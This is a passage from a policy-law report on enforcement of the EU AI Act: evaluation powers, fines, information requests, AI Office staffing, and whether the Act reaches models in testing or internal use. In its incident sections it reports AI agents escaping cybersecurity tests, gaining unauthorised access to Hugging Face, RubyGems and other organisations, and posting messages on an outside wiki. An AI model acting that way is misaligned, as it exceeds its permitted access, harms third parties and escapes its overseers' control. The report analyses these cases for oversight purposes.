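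Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

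With the weights, officials could run our developer's model without its filter and then test the filter separately, which they could not do through a customer's account.

The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging of how officials use the model. Otherwise the provider could see which questions officials asked and train the next version to answer exactly those questions well.

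The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally selects them through an open call, but can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it can count against many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned by working with the companies that make them. The rule does not exclude them automatically. The provider may also send the Commission its objections to an expert.

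### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" three kinds of measure when necessary and appropriate. Despite the mild verb, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine, so these requests work as orders. The Commission can tell a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it);
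- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties for the most capable models. If our developer had poor cybersecurity, the Commission could not simply order it to comply with Article 55. It could fine the developer for the breach, or evaluate the model and then order the developer to reduce the risk. It could also restrict sales of the model. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation for this, but a court would probably expect good evidence that so drastic a step was necessary.

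The omission probably matters less than it seems, because most companies would rather fix a problem than pay a fine for it. Before ordering anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Our developer might promise to limit the model's riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked. Such agreements are likely to be common because they spare both sides a long dispute.

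An order to withdraw an open model would stop the developer from offering it but would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

Evaluations take time, so the implementing regulation also provides for interim measures. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

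The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them, and Article 101 allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. A provider could argue that blocking a product is neither an arrangement nor a safeguard, and that an implementing regulation cannot add a power that Parliament and the Council did not grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies when it can do so. That answer seems reasonable, but the first company to lose access to the European market through an interim measure would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

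### Fines and the right to reply

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be more than its annual turnover, but it would be unlikely to face that amount because fines must be proportionate.

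The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
- refusing a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that tested carefully but still missed a danger should not be fined. The Future of Life Institute thinks "relevant rules" probably also cover procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and commitments under the Code.

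The Commission can fine a provider without an earlier evaluation or order, but it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, as long as they do not show it to the provider.

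*Article 94* also gives providers the general procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance regulation. Providers can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. Many models stay on sale for much less than five years, so the Commission can still fine a developer that has already replaced the model.

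### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August, when it sent out requests for information, but published accounts differ on the date and the recipients. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". That date fits Euractiv's report of 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the requests had gone out that week.

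Other outlets give later dates. The summary of Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says the Commission sent the requests on 29 August, but the article itself says Virkkunen confirmed them that day. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September. Most of these dates are consistent if the Commission sent the letters on 24 August and confirmed them more than once afterwards.

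It is unclear which companies received the questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond to Euractiv. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients but acknowledges that the Commission had published no full list. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported requests to those two companies on much the same subjects, so these may be the same letters.

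The safety questions covered four subjects, by Virkkunen's account:

- how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

All four correspond to commitments in the Code's safety chapter, so a company that had followed the Code should have had most of the answers on file.

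Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It chose companies that had not published a training summary on the official template or had not answered its informal questions. It did not send the safety requests to every provider either, because it had already been in close contact with some. A company that did not receive one may therefore have cooperated earlier, and receiving a request does not mean that the Commission has accused a company of breaking the rules.

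Mätzler describes the requests a little differently, as a general set of questions with extra ones on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission has not published the letters, so it is hard to tell whether it sent two kinds of request or one with an optional part. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation, an order or a fine since sending them.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

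Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit shortly before the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, cited a reply by Virkkunen to a member of Parliament that gave a total of more than 140 people in the Office, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two reports may describe the same unit at different times, so adding their figures could count the same people twice.

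Whether about 40 people are enough depends on how many providers and models they have to oversee. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had 5 to 15 providers in mind, which would leave between two and eight officials for each. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, which would mean roughly three to eight models for each member of a 40-person unit, although some of those models may never be sold in the EU.

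If one thorough evaluation takes five officials two months, a unit of 40 doing nothing else could finish 48 a year. But its members also have to read safety frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and answer complaints. Since August the Office has also had to supervise many of the products that developers build on their own models, although other units may do that work. A dozen serious evaluations a year seems a more realistic guess, which would be enough to examine the leading developers but not to check every model they release.

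Providers must test their own models, so the Office mainly needs to know which of their answers to distrust, and it relies heavily on others for that information. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", 高 reports. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

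Outside experts can help the AI Office find cases to pursue. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years, and most work in universities. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, is a member. The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models. It can also send the Office a qualified alert if a majority of members support it (at least 31 if all seats are filled). The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

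The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The members also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The Commission does not appear to have published any conclusions or announced an alert. The panel gives the Office access to far more expertise than it could hire quickly, but its members have other jobs and cannot replace permanent staff.

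The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose abilities had prompted questions in Parliament about whether the EU could enforce its rules. This could help with cyber offence, one of the four risks in the Code, but ENISA does not specialise in biological weapons or manipulation. A company that offers access can also usually set the terms, whereas the Commission sets them under Article 92.

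## Do the rules reach models that are still being tested or used only inside a company?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release, when developers test it for months and their own staff may already be using it for everyday work. The Act exempts most testing, is unclear about use inside a company, and does not mention models that break out of a test and enter someone else's computers. Models did this several times in 2026, and the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate two of the companies involved.

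### What the Act exempts

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or that put systems into service. The Act uses "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, only for systems. On its plain wording, the Act therefore covers a general-purpose model when its developer first supplies it on the EU market in the course of business.

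Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before its release or first use. Article 2(6) exempts, with no end date, systems and models built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. A legal commentary in Huxiu concludes that together these provisions may leave unreleased models outside the duties on documentation, testing and incident reporting, and calls this a structural gap.

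The exemptions make sense for most products as long as the tests stay inside the laboratory. A company that tries out a tumour detector on old scans can't harm a patient, and few researchers could work if every failed experiment needed a conformity assessment. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out a hiring tool on actual applicants.

### Duties that reach back before release

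Other parts of the Act seem to apply much earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold can begin months before training ends. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

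These statements are consistent with Article 2(8) if the early duties apply only to models that the developer later releases. The high-risk rules work similarly. A company building a hiring tool chooses the training data long before it sells the tool, and the exemption covers that work at the time. Once the tool is on sale, an authority can examine the data and find that the company broke the law. Similarly, a developer that releases a model would have to show that it had assessed the risks during training.

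On this reading, a developer that scraps a model after a dangerous test has no obligations for it. The duty to notify is harder to reconcile with this reading, because it applies before anyone can be sure that the model will reach the market. A developer could argue that the duty binds only companies planning a release. The Commission could answer that lawmakers would probably not have required early notice if they had wanted regulators to ignore a model until it reached the market.

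### When a company uses its own model

A model that only its developer uses is a harder case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the Cambridge Commentary on the Act's model rules, analyses it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The memorandum defines "internal deployment" as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. This may be permanent or temporary. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

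Researchers worry most about companies using models internally to develop AI. If models design and train their successors, capabilities could advance faster than people can check them. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, so Pistillo looks for an implied one in its general rules on scope.

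The clearest support for applying the Act to internal use is its definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An AI developer that gives its Paris office an internal programming assistant would therefore seem to come under the Act, like a bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool.

Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that might cover internal use. The Act's definition depends on supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity" and does not require a sale. The Commission's general guide to product law describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation explicitly includes use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo doubts that this reading respects the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference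 between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

The remaining arguments depend on where people use the system or its output. The Act covers deployers in the EU, and a developer's European staff could count as deployers of its internal system. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, an American company might run an AI research agent in California and send the results to engineers in Dublin.

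Three of these four arguments concern only systems, not models. A programming assistant is not on the high-risk list, so its developer would have almost no duties even if the Act covered it. The duties to assess loss of control and protect against theft come from Article 55, which applies to models. Internal use therefore matters for frontier oversight mainly if it also brings the model under the Act.

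### The link between system and model

Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers rarely give staff a bare model. They add an interface, tools and permission to act, which turn it into a system. On Pistillo's reading, most internal use of frontier models in the EU would therefore trigger the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

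This is the memorandum's best argument, because it connects the clear words "own use" with the duties that matter. But a recital can only help interpret the law, and the operative text leaves "putting into service" out of its list of what brings a model under the Act. A court might conclude that lawmakers omitted the phrase on purpose.

The same recital contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal work, as long as that work is not "essential" to supplying its customers and does not affect people's rights. The Act does not explain what "essential" means. A model that books meeting rooms would clearly be exempt. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify, because the company could probably build the product without it, but perhaps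 not nearly as fast. The Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, so the Commission seems to accept that some internal use counts.

Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is persuasive as policy but less so as a legal argument, because the Act would impose no duties for most of the weaker systems anyway.

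Geography may be a bigger obstacle to applying the rules than the issues above. If an American developer lets only its Californian staff use a model, and none of the output reaches Europe, the rules hardly apply, even on the broadest reading. Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". A cautious developer could try to avoid the rules by keeping its strongest internal model away from its European offices.

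### How much research is exempt?

A developer might answer all these arguments by describing its internal work as research. Article 2(6) exempts models "specifically" developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This is a weak defence, because the exemption does not cover a model that the company also intends to sell. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used in research remain under the Act. It also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

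Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for product-oriented research, such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. In AI, scientific research might include training a small model with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it. Developing better training methods for a commercial model, or ways to use its chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

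The comparison is useful but not decisive. Scientific research can be enormous, as Pistillo concedes, citing CERN's particle collider. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is also a broad category that includes privately funded technological development, so a developer's lawyers could cite that law instead. A study's purpose doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer may use a method discovered in basic research to train next year's product. Still, courts could decide many cases on the words "sole purpose" alone.

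Article 2(8) matters more for frontier developers. Pistillo points out that it exempts work on a model but not work that the model does. Engineers who test a new model's programming skills are exempt. If they then let it write code that the company relies on, they are using the model, and the exemption arguably no longer applies.

| Activity | Narrow reading of the Act | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
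| Training a small model with a hidden flaw, only to study it | Exempt | Exempt |
| Testing a new model before anyone uses it | Exempt | Exempt |
| Staff in Paris using an unreleased model to write production code | Outside, because the model is not on the market | Covered once the model is part of a system |
| Selling the model in the EU | Covered | Covered |

Inside a company, testing a model can be hard to distinguish from using it. A developer may give an unreleased model real programming tasks partly to see how well it does them, and could call this testing for months. The Act does not specify how much of training, later improvement and trial use the exemption covers.

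### Models that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Soares reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

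All three cases happened during tests, which even Pistillo's reading leaves outside the Act until the company puts the model to use. The question here is therefore whether an accident can end the exemption, which is separate from whether the Act covers ordinary internal deployment.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. OpenAI's report does not prove that the company accepts that the Act applies to testing, because a company may report an incident to be safe.

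Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a second incident report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki from Graz as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission told Reuters two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The next day, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report. But on 18 September Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Some outlets may have confused it with the Hugging Face report, but the published accounts are not enough to tell.

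If OpenAI did report the wiki case, Hennis's doubt seems justified. Agents that leave messages on someone else's website are a warning sign, but they do not seem to have caused the death, serious damage or other grave harm that makes an incident "serious" under the Act.

The RubyGems case is less clear. On 11 September independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said their tasks were harmless and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws.

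A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case but had received no formal report. The Act may not have required one, although Soares says it did. Four days without new accounts may not amount to serious harm to property, and if the exemption for testing applied, OpenAI had no duty to report at all. The case shows how much the Office depends on others to discover incidents, since outside researchers made this one public four months later.

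### Talk of recall, then questions

On the day the RubyGems findings appeared, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents.

A recall would do little about an unreleased model, because there are no customers to recall it from. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit thinks regulators should ask how to prevent the next incident, and suggests, for example, restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would address the danger more directly than a sales ban, but the Commission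 would first need to establish that it can give orders about a test.

Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, believes the Commission already has the powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks resources and political backing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure and sees no consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market.

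By October the Commission had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but a request for information is only a preliminary step. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents both companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. The panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Euronews.

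These letters may not have been part of the August round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that dates them to October and says the Commission asked for more detail on the break-ins, including whether they affected any EU-based organisations. If that date is right, the Commission moved from general safety questions to ones about particular incidents in under two months.

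Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or a finding that either company had broken the Act.

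### Does an escape end the exemption?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a developer has put an agent into service when it escapes.

By contrast, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. That company operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

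The Act's text supports Scannell's view on the narrow point. Market placement and putting into service both require supply, and OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. Putting into service also requires that the supply be for an intended purpose, which can hardly include breaking into another company. Even if the escape had put a system into service, the operative text applies the model duties only to market placement.

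The official's test, an impact on the EU market, does not appear in Article 2(1). The definition of systemic risk uses similar words, but they describe which risks a provider must assess, not when the Act begins to apply. The rule on output used in the EU also fits poorly, because it covers systems rather than models, and a company that suffers a break-in is not using the intruder's output in any ordinary sense.

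The Commission might instead argue that an escaped agent is being tested in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. That definition fits a planned trial of a hiring tool much better than an agent's accidental escape.

Another problem with the virus comparison is that it is a good argument for regulating laboratories, but the official accepts that the Commission can't enforce the Act inside a laboratory. Whether a developer was held responsible for careless containment would then depend on whom its agent happened to attack. The AI Office could deal with the failure if the victim had European customers, but not if all the victim's customers were in Japan.

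Gori mentions a similar problem in the EU's rules on product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it. The second approach is fairer to careful developers and more useful to everyone else. But the Act can support that approach only through a duty that already applied before the escape.

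The theory that Bloomberg's sources described, a failure of risk assessment, comes closer to this. It treats the escape as evidence that a provider neglected its duties under Article 55, not as the event that created those duties. If OpenAI or Anthropic later released the model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk of losing control during development. If the company never released the model, this argument would not apply. Both companies signed the Code, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law's scope.

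### If the model was already on sale

The Commission would have a much stronger case if the escaped model was already on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before market placement, so it would not cover a later test of the same model. The provider would already have had to assess systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

This may matter for the Hugging Face case. Euronews said the incidents happened before the models' release in the EU, but The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. Customers can normally use a flagship model, but that does not establish whether Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, or whether OpenAI was testing the version it sold. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

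OpenAI might argue that a test version with weaker safeguards was a separate, unreleased model. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, all versions from the same main training run count as one model, so removing a safeguard would not create a new model. This seems right for safety duties, since a developer could otherwise escape them by making its model less safe. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts would probably hesitate to accept an argument that would allow this.

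The guidelines would treat a model from a new training run as separate, even if the developer planned to sell it under a familiar name, and the exemption would cover its tests. If a released model and an unreleased one escaped together, the Commission could base its case on the released one, but it would need to show what that model contributed. Requesting information from the developer would be a good way to find out, because only the developer has the training records and test logs.

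Under this distinction, a developer could be fined for carelessly testing last year's model but might not be fined for testing a stronger, unreleased model just as carelessly, even though the second test is more dangerous.

Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale or a required incident report that the provider had not filed.

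## Does a law built around uses limit oversight of frontier models?

Some of the AI Act's weaknesses come from its design as a product-safety law. For example, a company may be able to test a dangerous model carelessly without breaking the Act, as long as it never puts the model on the market. This suggests that product-safety law is a poor tool for overseeing frontier AI. Other weaknesses come from the political bargain of 2023, the use of compute as a measure of danger, or the AI Office's limited resources.

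### The case that product-safety law is the wrong frame

Gardhouse and colleagues make this case about AI agents. They argue that the Act treats models and systems as separate products, and assumes that a company can describe each product at release, that the risks then stay fairly stable, and that each risk has an identifiable company to manage it. Agents fit these assumptions badly because their risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings people give them, often after release.

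Suppose a shop introduces a customer-service AI agent that can only answer questions, and six months later lets it issue refunds and edit customers' accounts. The agent can now do much more damage, but the Act's high-risk duties still don't apply because customer service is not a high-risk use. The companies that make the agent's tools may have no direct duties either, because under the Act they are neither model providers nor system providers.

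Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the timing of oversight. No authority has to approve a model before release, and regulators receive most of their information by the time it is released, so an accurate report may soon be out of date. The Code of Practice partly addresses this for the most capable models by requiring monitoring after release and, normally, an updated report every six months. But periodic reports may not show how agents behave in practice, so Gardhouse and colleagues want continuous monitoring.

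The lack of prior approval is a weaker argument against product-safety law, because that law requires an outside check before sale for some goods, such as surgical robots. Lawmakers could have required such a check for frontier models too, but even Parliament's Article 28b did not.

The definition of systemic risk shows the influence of market law more clearly, because it covers only risks with a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues think this wording may come from the Act's product-safety roots and its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. On a narrow reading, a provider could ignore damage to democratic debate that had little economic effect. They prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights help define the market that EU law creates. They point out that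 the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but no such condition, so Article 114 did not require one.

### The case that the model rules stand apart

Kutterer, a member of the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, considers the model rules consistent with the Act's original approach. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer argues that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so lawmakers added a category for them. This widened the law but kept the idea that duties should depend on risk. The new rules bind only a few companies but help everyone who builds on those companies' models.

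The text of Article 55 supports this view, since it requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the model's risks whether it is sold for programming, tutoring or filtering spam. Once a frontier model is on the market, the use tiers do not limit what the Commission can ask about it.

But Kutterer's argument is mainly about whether the law is coherent. A coherent law can still apply too late, and the scope of the model rules, like that of the Act in general, depends on the market. Carey identifies another gap, between the rules for models and the rules for systems. People usually encounter a model's risks through products, but a product built on a model with the full systemic-risk duties can have only transparency duties unless it has a high-risk use.

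### The case for regulating only uses

France, Germany and Italy defended this position in their joint paper of November 2023, and Google had asked for much the same a month earlier. They argued that risk comes from how people apply AI. The same model can write a charity's appeal or a fraudster's email, and a regulator can't tell which it will be by examining only the model. But a regulator can check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Rules for models also burden harmless uses.

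Agents have made this argument stronger than it was in 2023. If an agent's danger depends largely on its tools and permissions, as Gardhouse and colleagues believe, then tests of the model alone can't fully assess that danger.

The argument is much weaker for the risks that the Code covers. A criminal who uses a model to write malware will not carry out a conformity assessment, and neither will a thief who has copied its weights. If a model breaks out of a test, nobody has chosen a use. In each case, the developer is the only company that could have taken precautions beforehand.

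Cost is another reason to regulate models. Hacker thinks the developer can most cheaply prevent harm from faults that come from training, which makes it what economists call the "least-cost avoider".

Regulating only uses might not be simpler. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 appliedAI Initiative study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

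### The case that the systemic-risk tier covers too little

Hacker and colleagues object to treating only the most advanced models as posing systemic risk. They argue that the Act confuses the question of which risks are systemic with the question of which companies should have extra duties. As a counterexample, they cite image models well behind the frontier, which people have used to make fake sexual images.

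Kutterer raises a similar doubt about the system card for GPT-4, in which OpenAI described the model's risks. Researchers had already found most of those risks in smaller models. The new risk was that GPT-4, when linked to other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

Much depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

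- The whole category of risk must be new. This would exclude many serious risks, since older models can also help with cyberattacks.
- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would include almost anything that generated text can cause.
- The most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater. Help with biological weapons could qualify on this basis.

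They prefer a broad reading but conclude that the law best supports the last one. Under that reading, false statements by chatbots are hard to include, because better models generally make fewer of them. One study they cite found that the rate of invented content was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They think large-scale discrimination can still qualify, mainly because so many people use the most advanced models, although the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed.

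They propose defining systemic risk by the harm and stating separately which models must comply with Article 55. Lawmakers could still openly exempt small companies to save costs, without implying that their models are harmless. This would make the reason for any exemption clear and the law easier to interpret. It would protect people from smaller models only if lawmakers also extended some of the duties to those models.

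The use tiers address some everyday harms better than the rules for general-purpose models do. For example, the ban on "nudification" apps covers an app however little computation went into its model. But most chatbots that give false information are not on the high-risk list, so neither set of rules deals well with that problem.

### Sorting the weaknesses by cause

The EU could fix these weaknesses with guidelines, a revised Code, a delegated act or a new law. Guidelines and the Code are the easiest to change but have the least legal force. Delegated acts are binding, but Carey notes that they cannot alter a law's essential elements, so changing those requires a new law.

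| Weakness | Main cause | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and some internal use fall outside the Act | Market-based design | New law; guidelines could clarify internal use |
| Systemic risks must affect the "Union market" | Market-based design | Guidelines for a broad reading; new law to remove the words |
| Duties don't grow when an agent gains new tools | Use-based design | Revised Code for systemic-risk models; new law for other agents |
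| Hazardous narrow models, such as ESM3, can escape both sets of rules | Use-based design | New law; guidelines might bring in a few |
| Systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced models | Political compromise | New law |
| Ordinary models need no safety tests or security | Political compromise | New law; a delegated act could lower the threshold |
| No approval before release | Political compromise | New law |
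| Companies set their own limits on acceptable risk | Political compromise | Revised Code |
| The compute threshold catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones | Compute proxy | Delegated act, but only in part |
| The AI Office lacks staff and computing power | Regulator's resources | More money |

Several of these weaknesses have more than one cause. ESM3, for example, is far below the compute threshold and is also too narrow to count as general-purpose. The table puts it under use-based design because the Act leaves narrow models to the use tiers, on the assumption that a narrow model's purpose shows how dangerous it is. That assumption holds for a tumour detector but not for a model that can design proteins. Kutterer also suggested that lawmakers might need to extend the model duties to highly capable narrow AI.

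Lawmakers could have avoided every weakness in the "political compromise" rows without giving up product-safety law. Parliament's 2023 text, for example, was part of a product-safety law and still required risk assessment and cybersecurity for all foundation models. The restriction to the most advanced models is also a political compromise, because lawmakers chose to reserve heavy duties for a small group.

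The weaknesses from the market-based and use-based design are fewer but harder to fix. The Commission could issue guidelines that cover more internal use, but the Court of Justice might reject them. The Commission has even less room to interpret the testing exemption, because the text grants that exemption explicitly.

Lawmakers can amend the Act, as they did through the Digital Omnibus less than two years after the Act entered into force, but they used the Omnibus mainly to postpone and simplify duties. Asking Parliament and the Council to close the gap for testing also gives opponents of the model rules a chance to weaken them.

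Fixing the AI Office's shortage of resources requires no new rules, and even a well-drafted law would be of little use if the Office could not hire people to apply it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed 100 staff for the Office's safety unit, which had just over 40 at the latest count, and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that the Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 at leading AI companies' European offices. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not specify how the AI Office should get the computing power for its tests.

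### What frontier-only laws do differently

California and New York have passed laws that regulate only the companies that train frontier models. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act (amended text published by the New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two texts as nearly identical, with New York's stricter in places.

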